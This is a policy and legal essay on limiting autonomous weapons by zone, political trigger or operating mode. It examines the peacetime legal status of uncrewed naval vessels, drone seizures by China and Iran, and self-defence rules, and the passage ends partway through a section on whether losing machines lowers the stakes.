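# Restricting weapon autonomy in contested zones and in peacetime

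## What limits on weapon autonomy by place and time are

Limits on weapon autonomy by place and time are rules that forbid a machine to open fire on its own in certain areas or political circumstances, while leaving it in service everywhere else. For example, a navy might own an armed drone boat that can fight without supervision in a war, but promise that only a person will give the order to fire near a disputed island or before a war has begun. Most proposals concern places where rival forces meet without being at war, such as the South China Sea or the China-India border. Their purpose is to keep an encounter there from growing into a war that neither government chose.

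The United States is now reorganising its rules and forces around autonomous weapons. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on these weapons within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. By December, an internal Pentagon memo had set deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

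### Weapons, vehicles and the authority to fire

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Engaging a target means using force against it. This definition is close to those in the US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) and the draft of the CCW GGE (2025), a group of government experts who negotiate in Geneva. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, notes that states have not agreed on any definition.

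An uncrewed system is a vehicle with nobody aboard. It may be steered by a remote pilot, by its own software, or by each in turn. Observers usually cannot tell which, because the difference lies in the software. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, a charity adviser's notes on a 2023 workshop in Washington, gives this as one reason the organisers treated all uncrewed craft as a single category.

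Engagement authority is permission to open fire on a target. A person can hold it, or a commander can delegate it to a machine in advance. It is separate from autonomy in navigation. A boat that plots its own course, avoids collisions and heads home after losing its radio link is not an autonomous weapon if its gun stays locked until a person picks a target. The Department of Defense excludes unarmed platforms from its directive. It classifies an armed one as semi-autonomous if an operator has chosen the individual target or a specific group, such as a particular tank formation, even when software finds, tracks and ranks targets and times the shot.

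The human role in the decision to fire varies. Under remote control, an operator elsewhere directs the vehicle and decides on each engagement, which specialists call having a human "in the loop". In supervised operation, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it. In unsupervised operation, nobody can intervene. The Department of Defense counts both supervised and unsupervised weapons as autonomous, and asks only that every system allow "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not require manual control. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would make this standard more specific by requiring, among other things, human supervision, a way to terminate an engagement and records of how the system selected its targets.

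The same weapon can often run in more than one of these ways. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril that can recognise and track targets and coordinate with other drones. In 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Russia's V2U, by contrast, reportedly selects and attacks targets by itself where jamming rules out radio control. Limits by place and time are thus possible because autonomy in opening fire is partly a setting, which a state can switch off at a boundary. However, a rival would not be able to see if the state switched it back on.

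The autonomy setting can also be outside the vehicle. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system, wherever it runs. If so, a rule that covered only the systems aboard a drone boat would miss cases where a program ashore picks the target and the boat only carries out its commands.

### Peacetime, crisis and armed conflict

Peacetime here means any situation below the legal threshold of armed conflict, including a crisis in which tension is high and forces are on alert. In peacetime, the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and the law of the sea and human rights law also apply. In armed conflict, the law of armed conflict permits attacks on enemy combatants and military objectives so long as the attackers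 distinguish them from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take precautions.

The difference between war and peacetime matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. In war, an enemy frigate is a lawful target because it is an enemy warship, and software can learn to recognise a frigate. In peacetime, only the frigate's conduct can make it a target, so whoever decides to fire must judge whether a close pass is an attack, the start of one, or intimidation. States narrow the decision further through rules of engagement, which are orders to their own forces on when and how to use force.

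### Five kinds of limit

Many of the proposals appear in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. CNAS presents them as confidence-building measures, which are steps such as notifications, rules of conduct or operating limits that help prevent unintended conflict. These proposals and related ideas from elsewhere fall into five kinds.

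- Limits by place create an autonomy-restricted zone, for instance around overlapping territorial claims. The rule may exclude all uncrewed systems, only armed ones, or only autonomous engagement. Excluding all of them also deals with navigation, since a drone that strays across a border can raise tension without firing.
- Limits by political condition keep a machine's engagement authority switched off until something happens: a head of government gives an order, say, or the other side attacks. Such a condition is a hostilities trigger.
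- Limits by operating mode allow the weapon to be present and armed but restrict how it runs. A state might forbid automatic mode, in which a defensive weapon fires on qualifying tracks unless a person stops it. It might also adopt what CNAS calls a "shoot-second posture", in which a machine may only return fire.
- Limits by what lies nearby keep autonomous weapons away from sensitive objects, above all nuclear forces and the sensors that warn of a nuclear attack. Where the object is a submarine or a mobile launcher, the protected area moves with it.
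- Limits on the parameters of a single use, or scope limits, cap target types, duration, area and number of engagements.

American policy already includes a version of these limits. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or get further input from an operator. In a letter to the defence secretary about the planned revision of this policy, US senator Gallego (2026) describes this as keeping the weapons "geographically delimited in use". But the commander sets the limits, and the area could be a disputed island rather than a battlefield.

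A ban on the weapon itself differs from all of these because it applies everywhere, in both war and peace. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that have called for one, chiefly on ethical grounds. The United States does not support a ban, and its policy does not prohibit such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and confine the rest to targets that are military by nature. A limit by place or time offers little to people who believe that a machine should never decide to kill, because it can allow that once war begins. But it could give people who worry chiefly about accidental war much of what they want, and a government could agree to it without giving up a weapon it expects to need.

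### The argument from escalation risk

The main argument for these limits applies even when the weapons work as intended. CNAS, which develops most of it, starts from the fact that rival forces often meet in disputed areas, including the India–Pakistan border, the Black Sea and Syria. Drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. Few such incidents lead to war, but the armed forces that handled them relied on human decisions, so this record is only indirect evidence for or against autonomous weapons.

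The next premise is that people can follow broad guidance, such as CNAS's example, "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". A captain with those orders can shadow an intruder, block its path, ask for advice or decide that an earlier instruction no longer fits. When Indian and Chinese troops clashed in the Himalayas in 2020, they generally avoided using firearms, consistent with earlier agreements. CNAS judges that such norms probably reduced the death toll.

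Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article mostly about nuclear risk, points out that people also make fatal mistakes when they are tired, angry or undertrained, and that algorithms might reduce these mistakes. CNAS concedes that governments have imperfect control over crewed forces. In the War of 1812, for example, British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because the news had not arrived.

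Another part of the argument is that machines execute fixed rules even when the rules have stopped making sense, and that no commander can foresee every situation at a contested border. A government that sends an autonomous weapon there therefore commits itself in advance to actions it may not want. If the communications link fails, the government cannot call the weapon back.

This premise is outdated. CNAS wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand broad guidance, but general-purpose models now take loosely worded instructions, work out the steps and carry them out. Just Security reports that the company Scale AI already promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI would plan and execute multi-step actions. Horowitz, who is less worried than many about military AI, expressly excludes systems that can follow broad, nonspecific instructions, so the article does not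 settle how far commanders should trust them.

Skill at office work or programming is weak evidence of good judgement in an armed standoff, where the other side may be trying to deceive and there are few past cases to learn from. Many weapons run on much simpler software than the best models. Israel's Harpy, for example, dates from the early 1990s and attacks the source of any radar emissions it detects. However well a machine interprets its orders, the people it fires on may not know whether its government intended the shot. CNAS notes that crewed forces create the same doubt, but autonomy adds the possibility that no person intended the shot. Better interpretation could make the weapon harder to predict, whereas a rival can learn to rely on a fixed rule such as "never fire first".

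The last premise compares the harm from the two possible mistakes. An uncrewed boat that wrongly holds fire may be lost, while one that wrongly shoots may kill another state's sailors and set off a war. CNAS itself observes that in most cases people would still choose how to respond, so one bad shot need not lead to a war. If rivals learn that the boat will never shoot, they can tow it away, and its owner also loses the technology aboard and perhaps some of its hold on the disputed area. The comparison therefore favours restraint most clearly in a single encounter, and less clearly over many if each seizure encourages the next.

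If the premises hold, a person should decide whether to fire. One objection, drawn from Horowitz's article, is that a formal limit may be unnecessary because leaders already dislike restricting their own options in a crisis and militaries want control over their weapons. If so, they should give up little by declaring the limit. Another concern is that the person will approve whatever the machine recommends, though Horowitz expects such overtrust to fade as users gain experience. The requirement also works only if the person and the weapon can communicate, and armed forces want autonomy largely because an enemy will jam their links.

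### The reef case

Suppose two states at peace claim the same reef. One keeps an armed uncrewed vessel on patrol there, with orders to uphold the claim without starting a fight. The vessel steers itself and carries a light gun. An operator ashore can aim and fire the gun, supervise software that does so, or let the software act alone. A coastguard cutter from the other state turns towards the vessel at speed, just as jamming cuts the link to shore. The cutter's captain may intend to ram the vessel, board it or pass close by. The operator cannot see what is happening or tell whether the jamming comes from the cutter or from a warship over the horizon.

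The situation is plausible. Founders Pledge describes a 2023 workshop in which participants played through a crisis set in the Spratly Islands in 2030, with large numbers of American and Chinese autonomous systems in the air and at sea.

A limit by place would have kept the vessel, or at least its gun, away from the reef. A hostilities trigger that only a government order could satisfy would keep the gun locked, because no one has given the order. A rule that allowed only supervised operation would work only if the software locked the gun when the link failed. Otherwise, the jamming would leave the gun operating unsupervised. A limit tied to nuclear forces would not apply unless a missile submarine or a warning radar were nearby. Scope limits would stop the gun from firing only if they excluded coastguard ships as targets, because the cutter is inside the patrol area during patrol hours.

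## The legal status of uncrewed military vehicles in peacetime

The captain of the coastguard cutter in the reef case needs to know whether sailors may legally board the uncrewed vessel or tow it away. That depends on the vessel's legal status, which governments disagree about. Most of the relevant rules are in the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which diplomats concluded in 1982 with crewed ships in mind.

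### What depends on status

A warship has sovereign immunity, so no other state may arrest, search or inspect it. Foreign officials may board only with the commanding officer's permission. If the ship breaks a coastal state's rules, that state can complain through diplomatic channels or order the ship out of its territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from its coast. The US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard set out these rules in their *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022). Other government ships have the same immunity while on non-commercial service.

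Ships of all states may also cross a foreign territorial sea under the right of innocent passage. The crossing must be continuous and quick. A ship loses the right if it does anything that harms the coastal state's security, such as collecting intelligence or launching a military device. States disagree on whether warships need permission first. Chinese law requires it, but the United States says they do not need it. In straits that connect two stretches of open sea, ships have a stronger right of transit passage, which the coastal state may not suspend. A floating craft that does not count as a ship has no right of innocent passage of its own.

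Status also affects who may use force. The Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* explains that in an international armed conflict, only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea, such as enforcing a blockade or capturing enemy merchant ships. Some peacetime police powers, such as seizing pirate ships, belong only to warships, military aircraft and clearly marked, authorised government craft. But a warship has no general permission to open fire in peacetime, so classifying a drone boat as a warship does not authorise the use of its gun. The boat's status may also affect whether its owner can use force to protect it under the law of self-defence.

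### Testing an uncrewed vessel against Article 29

The definition of a warship in Article 29 of the Convention grew out of efforts to end privateering, in which governments licensed private captains to attack enemy shipping. States renounced the practice in 1856, and a 1907 treaty set conditions for turning a merchant ship into a warship. *From technology to law*, a legal article on sea drones, traces this history and examines whether uncrewed craft meet each part of the modern definition.

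A warship must be a ship, a term the Convention does not define. According to *From technology to law*, maritime treaties do not include human presence in the definition, and most scholars agree that a vessel can be a ship with nobody aboard. The Singaporean research school RSIS (2024) disagrees because Article 94 of the Convention requires ships to have crews. However, that article requires a crew appropriate in number to the type of ship, so a navy could argue that the right number aboard is zero. Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, argue more cautiously that the answer depends on the craft and that many uncrewed craft may fall outside the definition.

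The ship must also belong to a state's armed forces and carry external marks of its nationality. This is the easiest condition to meet, since a navy can paint a number on a drone boat and fly an ensign from it. The marks may still be hard to read on a small craft that sits low in the water.

The ship must also be under the command of an officer commissioned by the government and named in the service list. The Convention does not specify where the officer must be. *From technology to law* accepts that an officer ashore can command a vessel under remote control or supervision, but not one that operates without human oversight, because software cannot hold a commission. This assumes that the software is in command, and a navy could reply that the commander is the officer who sent the vessel out and set its orders. The 2025 edition of the Newport Manual, an expert guide to the law of naval warfare,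 accepts that warships may be autonomous. Its drafters had already written in Defense One (2023) that states may commission uncrewed warships with immunity and the right to take part in strikes.

The last condition, that the ship be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline", is the hardest to meet. *From technology to law* reads this as requiring people on board, so a fully uncrewed vessel fails even if sailors ashore control it closely. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook instead interprets the condition as requiring neither the commander nor the crew to be on board.

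The word "manned" favours the strict reading. The rule's purpose favours the American reading, because sailors who operate a vessel from ashore under naval discipline are not privateers. Under either reading, a vessel operated only by private contractors would not be a warship. The strict reading also produces odd results. *From technology to law*, for example, would accept an otherwise automated vessel as a warship if it carried only a gun crew. An article in Lawfare, an American legal publication, raises a related problem: if a US drone boat carries a civilian mariner who can override its orders, it is unclear who is in command and whether the mariner's presence changes the boat's status.

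### The competing readings

A government that does not want to rely on the warship definition has other ways to classify its craft. Each has different consequences.

| Reading | Immunity from seizure | Innocent passage | Belligerent rights in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warship | Yes | Yes, though some states demand prior permission | Yes |
| Other government ship | Yes, on non-commercial service | Yes | No |
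| Part of its mother ship | Through the mother ship | Only as part of the mother ship's passage | Only through the mother ship |
| Equipment or weapon | Disputed | No | None of its own, though a state may fight with it |

The US Navy may designate an uncrewed system as a warship if a commissioned officer commands it and a disciplined crew operates it, remotely or otherwise. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by the Chinese think tank SCSPI, objects that Washington is trying to make international law by itself. American practice alone cannot settle what a treaty means for other countries, but other large navies may find the same interpretation convenient.

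Australia classifies its remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a broader category than warships. Treating a craft as a government ship gives it immunity without having to settle whether an uncrewed craft can be a warship, provided it counts as a ship.

The mother-ship reading is of limited use. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook allows a larger vessel in innocent passage to deploy uncrewed systems that are not ships, as long as their use is consistent with innocent passage. But it also lists launching any military device among the acts that end innocent passage, so a destroyer could hardly send out an armed drone boat in a foreign territorial sea and remain in innocent passage. The United States also does not need this reading to claim immunity, because it regards its small boats as immune property regardless of which ship launched them.

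In Britain, a registration committee decides whether each uncrewed maritime system is a vessel or a piece of equipment. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024), the committee considers the system's physical attributes and intended use, and project teams must supply more evidence of safety as the system becomes more autonomous or operates further from its controllers. Vessels on the defence register can fly a naval or government ensign. The committee's decision affects which safety rules apply, but it does not bind a foreign coastguard.

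*From technology to law* would treat most armed sea drones as weapons, comparable to mines and torpedoes. Ukraine's practice offers some support, since it calls its Magura boats naval drones or weapons and there is no public evidence that it has registered them as ships. The Newport Manual also classifies expendable boats full of explosives as weapons. But these examples come from a war and from craft that often destroy themselves on impact, so they are weak evidence about the legal status of a patrol boat that its owner expects to bring home.

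Classifying a craft as equipment would not remove its legal protection. In the American view, all state property on government service has immunity, which would protect a US drone under any of the four readings. *From technology to law* accepts that a drone might have immunity because of its government function even if it is not a warship. Ownership is therefore a better basis for immunity than the contested crew requirement. But ownership does not give a craft the right of passage, which belongs to ships. Schmitt and Goddard, in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, found it unclear whether uncrewed systems count as ships, and navies publish too little about their registers for outsiders to identify a settled practice.

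### Aircraft and underwater vehicles

The status of aerial military drones is clearer. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook's definition of military aircraft includes those that a crew under military discipline controls remotely or programs in advance. The United States claims the same immunity and navigation rights for its military drones as for its crewed military aircraft. But aircraft have no right of innocent passage. A military drone needs permission to fly over another state's land or territorial sea, unless it is in transit through a strait or similar sea lane or enters in distress.

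Underwater vehicles can exercise innocent passage only if they travel on the surface and show their flag. This is awkward for a small glider that spends most of its time submerged. The American handbook says that if a coastal state suspects a vessel's passage is not innocent, the state should first explain its concern and give the vessel a chance to respond. A submerged drone may be unable to receive that message.

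Identification can also fail after a drone is recovered. On 30 December 2024, a drone with Chinese markings was found off the Philippine province of Masbate. Corrales (2025) reported in *US to help examine drone found off Masbate* that the Philippines was analysing it with American help and that nobody had confirmed its origin. To claim immunity for a lost drone, a government has to admit owning it, which it may not want to do if the drone was spying.

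### The glider and the sail drones

On 15 December 2016, the US Navy survey ship *Bowditch* was about to recover two underwater gliders about 50 nautical miles northwest of Subic Bay in the Philippines. A Chinese submarine rescue ship launched a small boat and took one, according to Cronk's *Chinese Seize US Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea*. The naval lawyers Kraska and Pedrozo, writing in Lawfare, placed the incident in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, where the country has rights over resources but foreign ships may navigate freely.

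The United States demanded the return of the glider, which it called a "sovereign immune vessel". American officials said it had clear English markings telling people not to remove it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone* (2016). China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an "unidentified device" and dealt with it to protect passing ships and their crews, according to China Daily's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016). The ministry said they then discovered it was American. It agreed to return the glider but accused Washington of "hyping up" the matter, according to Fortune's *China to Return Seized US Drone* (2016).

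China returned the glider to an American destroyer on 19 December, near the site of the seizure. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016) still described the seizure as unlawful. The Chinese scholar Yan (2016) rejected the American legal claim in *The US Underwater Drone is not Entitled to Sovereign Immunity*, but China's defence ministry publicly justified the seizure on safety grounds. That explanation is hard to believe, because the *Bowditch* was nearby and trying to recover the glider.

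In 2022, Iran seized three American sail drones, which are small wind-powered boats that carry cameras and other sensors. On the night of 29 August, a ship of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps took one in tow in the Persian Gulf. The US Navy said the boat was US government property and had been in international waters. The US Navy sent a patrol ship and a helicopter, and the Iranian crew released the boat after about four hours. On 1 September, the Iranian warship *Jamaran* seized two more in the southern Red Sea. Iranian state television said the boats had been abandoned in a shipping route and Iran's navy had acted to prevent an accident. The US Navy replied that they had been outside the shipping lanes and posed no danger. Two American destroyers went to the scene, and Iran released the boats the next day.

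In both 2016 and 2022, the seizing government gave a safety reason and returned what it had taken. No court ruled on either dispute. The governments may have returned the equipment because they respected American property rights, or because they wanted to end the dispute after inspecting it. The sail drones were returned sooner than the glider, perhaps because American warships were on the scene, but there are too few seizures to establish this. These cases show that a claim of immunity may help a state recover an unarmed drone even if it does not prevent the capture.

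### Collision rules and the code for autonomous ships

The main collision rules date from 1972 and apply to naval as well as merchant ships. They require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing, and they assume that a crew can interpret what it sees and send signals. They include a signal for a vessel that cannot manoeuvre, but none for one that has lost contact with its operators and can still steer. Shugart (2024), a retired American submarine officer, argues in *Uncrewed but Confident* that governments need to revise the rules on lights, sound signals, distress signals and the responsibilities of remote operators. He also finds that existing US–China agreements on naval conduct appear to exclude uncrewed warships.

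Britain applies the collision rules to every autonomous system that it classifies as a vessel, though the UK Ministry of Defence allows operators or equipment elsewhere to perform some of the required functions. For systems classified as equipment, the ministry decides case by case whether the rules apply. Even when they don't, the operator must protect other people at sea, which may mean following the rules anyway when near other shipping.

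The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It covers navigation, communications, human oversight and the "fallback state" that a ship enters when it can no longer operate within its planned limits. The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), and the IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones where practicable. The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives a target of July 2030 for adopting a mandatory version, which would enter into force in January 2032.

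IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026) expressly excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. A navy could still adopt the code's standards, much as Britain asks that its autonomous vessels be as safe as comparable crewed ships. A documented fallback plan would be useful for a patrol boat that might lose its radio link, but the code does not cover what the boat's gun should do.

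The code also does not settle passage rights for the civilian ships it covers. Working from an advanced draft, Friedman (2026) notes in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* that an autonomous ship might unintentionally gather sensitive information about a coastal state, which could make its passage non-innocent. During the negotiations, one government restated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session*. Coastal states are unlikely to be less wary of armed autonomous ships than of civilian ones.

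### What this means for the reef vessel

Suppose the reef generates a territorial sea. Each claimant would regard the surrounding water as its own, and the cutter's government would see the patrol as an intrusion. The right of innocent passage would not protect the uncrewed vessel, because it is staying to uphold a claim rather than passing through. Its main protection would be immunity. If it is immune, the cutter's government may order it to leave and, if necessary, take steps to make it leave, but may not search or keep it. If it is only equipment, the cutter's captain could more easily argue that towing it away is a lawful way to remove a hazard. Each government could think that the other had acted illegally first.

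Jamming makes the legal problem worse because an order to leave might never reach the operator. On a strict view of command, the vessel might also stop being a warship when its officer loses contact with it. A rival could then remove the vessel's legal protection by jamming its link. Immunity based on state ownership and government service would continue if the link were lost, so the state would do better to rely on that.

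The owner could also register and mark the vessel, name an officer responsible for it, and make sure it follows the collision rules when the link fails. These steps would make it harder to describe the vessel as an unidentified hazard, though they would not force the other claimant to accept the vessel's status.

An agreement to keep autonomous weapons away from the reef would not have to resolve the dispute over status. But if it covered only "warships", either government could classify its armed boats as equipment and leave them there. A rule covering any uncrewed craft that carries a weapon would prevent this.

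## Self-defence by and for uncrewed systems

A state that seizes or sinks another state's uncrewed vessel may break the law, but this does not automatically entitle the owner's forces to open fire. Whether they may fire depends on the rules of self-defence, which governments developed to protect countries and the people who serve them. An uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to protect, and if its gun works without an operator, nobody is on the scene to judge whether an attack is under way.

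### Defence of the nation, the unit and property

National self-defence is a state's right, recognised in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, to use force in response to an armed attack. Unit self-defence is a commander's right to use force against an attack, or an imminent attack, on the unit. For example, a destroyer's captain may shoot down an incoming missile without asking the capital for permission. In the U.S. Marine Corps handbook, unit self-defence is an obligation as well as a right, and it extends to other American forces nearby. Defence of property is the use of force to protect things rather than people. American forces may also defend property that their rules of engagement designate for protection.

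Force used in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary if no other effective means would counter the threat. Under the American version of proportionality, the nature, intensity, scope and duration of the force must not exceed what a decisive response requires.

A test of imminence applies when the attack has not yet happened. The United States holds that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent and it has no reasonable alternative, because it might otherwise suffer a "potentially crippling first strike". The handbook warns that allies may differ on the law. The International Court of Justice expressed no view on imminent attacks in its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* because neither side had raised the issue.

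### Hostile act and hostile intent

Rules of engagement apply these tests by allowing units to open fire in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. In the American rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against American forces or designated property, including force that directly impedes the forces' mission. Hostile intent is the imminent threat of such force. A unit should give a warning if there is time. It may pursue an attacker only while the attacker continues to commit hostile acts or show hostile intent.

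A hostile act is usually a physical event, such as a shell striking the hull, and sensors can often detect it. Judging hostile intent means predicting what other people are about to do. A patrol boat that turns sharply towards a warship may be attacking, testing the crew's reactions or taking photographs. The same turn may be routine or alarming, depending on recent events. To interpret it, the captain can check whether the boat's guns are manned, call it on the radio, and consider what the same boats did last week and what the two governments have said since.

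The U.S. Marine Corps handbook requires whoever judges a threat to weigh everything that American forces know at that moment. Software can measure speed and bearing better than a person can, but a vessel that has lost its communications link has only its own sensor data and whatever its owner loaded beforehand. If rivals worked out what the software treats as hostile intent, they could stay just short of it, or provoke a shot and blame the owner.

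Human crews also misjudge intent, yet navies trust captains with the decision. CNAS argues that when a government delegates to a captain, a human still decides, only further down the chain of command. With an autonomous weapon, people decide before the encounter, when they write the software and activate the system. Better models could interpret a situation more intelligently, but they would still lack any information that jamming had cut off.

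### May a state use force to protect an empty vessel?

The American definitions do not require anyone to be aboard. An attack on a drone boat fits the definition of a hostile act if a navy operates the boat as part of its forces. If the navy classes the boat as equipment instead, the navy could still designate it as protected property. The dispute over whether the boat is a warship therefore matters less for self-defence than for immunity.

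Necessity and proportionality are more important constraints. A crew that steers an empty boat out of danger, or gets it back through diplomacy, has shown that it did not need to kill anyone. Iran seized American sail drones in 2022, and American warships recovered them without firing. On land, American personnel on security duties may use deadly force only against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or in a few other specified circumstances. That rule does not govern naval operations abroad, but it shows how reluctant a military can be to let its members kill to protect property.

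The case for using force to protect a machine is stronger when people depend on it. A drone boat may be screening a crewed ship from torpedoes, or its radar may provide the ship's only warning of a missile. An attack on the boat could then be the first step in an attack on the ship's crew.

### May the machine fire to protect itself?

The right of self-defence belongs to the state, whose commanders exercise it. A machine has no such right, so the legal question is whether a commander may delegate engagement authority to the machine in advance for self-defence. Any shot it fires would have to meet the same tests as a shot the commander ordered. The necessity test is especially difficult to meet, because the commander would have to conclude that no alternative will work in an encounter that has not happened yet.

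The usual argument for firing first is also weaker for an uncrewed system. Few governments would ask sailors to wait for a missile to hit before responding. A government can accept that risk for an uncrewed boat, and losing one boat is not a crippling first strike. So protecting the boat is a poor reason to let software act on its estimate of hostile intent.

Protecting people is a better reason to let an uncrewed system fire automatically than protecting the system itself. An uncrewed escort might have only seconds to intercept a missile heading for a crewed ship, and crewed ships already have defences that can fire automatically at such missiles. A rule that let a machine respond only to attacks on itself would prevent the escort from intercepting the missile.

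### Is destroying a drone an armed attack?

How a drone's owner may respond to a shootdown depends on how the law classifies it. An American F-16 shot down an armed Turkish drone over Syria. According to the Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum*, Türkiye could seek reparations if the shootdown was an unlawful use of force, but it could respond with force only if the destruction of the drone was serious enough to be an armed attack.

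In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks, the gravest uses of force, from less grave ones. It said that when a state sends irregular fighters across a border, the "scale and effects" of the operation determine whether it is an armed attack or a "mere frontier incident". By that test, the loss of a single small drone looks more like a frontier incident.

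The International Court of Justice (2003) applied the distinction at sea in the Oil Platforms case. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States attacked Iranian oil platforms three days later. In April 1988, a mine injured ten sailors on the American warship *Samuel B. Roberts*. The United States attacked more platforms and destroyed two Iranian frigates, among other targets. It called both operations self-defence. Iran denied responsibility for the missile and the mine, and suggested that Iraq might have been behind them.

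The court rejected the American defence. It did not rule out that mining a single military vessel could be enough to justify self-defence, but it placed the burden of proof on the United States. Investigators had found mines near the *Samuel B. Roberts* with serial numbers matching Iranian stocks. The court considered this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It also held that the 1988 operation would in any case have been a disproportionate response to an attack that damaged one warship and killed nobody.

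The court has not decided a case about an uncrewed vehicle. It was open to the single-vessel argument, which helps an owner whose large drone ship has been sunk, although the ship the court was considering had a crew. The court also considered the lack of deaths, which would count against a large response. Proof may be a bigger obstacle, because if a drone boat loses its link and then disappears, the owner may have no wreckage, witnesses or recording of the attacker.

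The American definition of a hostile act has no minimum level of gravity. An American commander could therefore return fire over an incident that the court would not call an armed attack. If the other government follows the court's approach, it may regard the American response as the first serious use of force. The two governments could then escalate, each believing it was acting in self-defence.

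### The shoot-second proposal

In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggested a "shoot-second posture", in which autonomous systems would fire only after being fired on. A state could declare this rule without waiting for an agreement, for example by stating that its autonomous ships will fire back if another ship fires at them. If every state adopted the rule, no autonomous system would fire the first shot. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to announcing that you will drive on the right, which works because everyone wants to avoid a crash.

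They offer the idea for further study but do not specifically recommend it. They also warn that such rules fail when breaking them brings an advantage. For example, before the First World War, the law required warships to follow certain procedures before attacking merchant ships. Submarines could comply only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare.

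The proposal combines a promise not to fire first with a threat to fire back. The promise means that software never has to judge hostile intent. The threat may deter attacks, but it requires software to recognise an attack, identify the attacker and determine when to stop. In the reef case, a foreign cutter approaches an armed uncrewed vessel that has lost its link, and whether the vessel may fire depends heavily on how "fired on" is defined.

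Suppose the cutter rams the vessel. Ramming can sink a small boat, but it isn't gunfire, so a literal rule would not let the vessel fire. If the rule counts ramming as an attack, the software has to distinguish a deliberate collision from an accidental one. Shugart recounts that in March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it. A drone programmed to fire a missile after a collision might have killed the pilot, even if the pilot had meant only to harass it.

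Jamming should not trigger return fire. It damages nothing by itself, and the vessel often cannot locate its source. However, it can be the first stage of an attack, and it also stops the owner from intervening.

Laser dazzling is harder to classify. A laser can injure people's eyes on a crewed ship, while on an uncrewed one it may blind a camera for a few minutes or destroy it. Shugart points out that, under a 2014 understanding between the United States and China, commanders should not aim lasers at personnel, but that the understanding does not cover blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors. A machine that treated a laser as an attack would have to return fire just as it lost some of the sensors it needs to aim.

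If sailors from the cutter board the vessel, a shoot-second rule, taken literally, protects them. The owner may lose the vessel, at least for a while, but nobody dies. The owner can reduce the loss by having the software erase sensitive data or disable the gun. A threat to shoot boarders would protect the vessel better, but carrying it out would mean killing people at close range over property of a kind that previous owners have recovered by requesting its return.

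Warning shots could defeat the rule. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook treats a warning shot as a signal, not a use of force. A coastguard may also fire into a ship's rudder or engines to stop it. The cutter's captain might fire across the bow of a vessel that did not obey an order to leave, without realising that jamming had blocked the order. A machine that treated any nearby gunfire as an attack would respond by shooting at the cutter's crew.

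The most dangerous test is a spoofed attack, in which an outsider feeds the vessel false radar signals, or fires at it from near the cutter, so that the vessel shoots at the wrong ship. In the Oil Platforms case, judges with years of evidence could not establish who had fired a missile or laid a mine, and software would have only seconds to decide. A false alarm could also start a fight between two machines that both follow the rule, since each would have recorded the other as firing first.

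A narrower rule would avoid much of this. It would let a machine shoot down incoming missiles and drones, but would require a person to decide whether to fire at the ship or battery that launched them. The machine could still mistake an aircraft for a missile. But it would not need to identify the attacker, and most of its targets would have nobody aboard.

### Whether losing machines lowers the stakes

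There is a serious argument that uncrewed systems make confrontations safer. If a rival destroys one, no sailors are killed or captured, so the owner can more easily let the matter drop.

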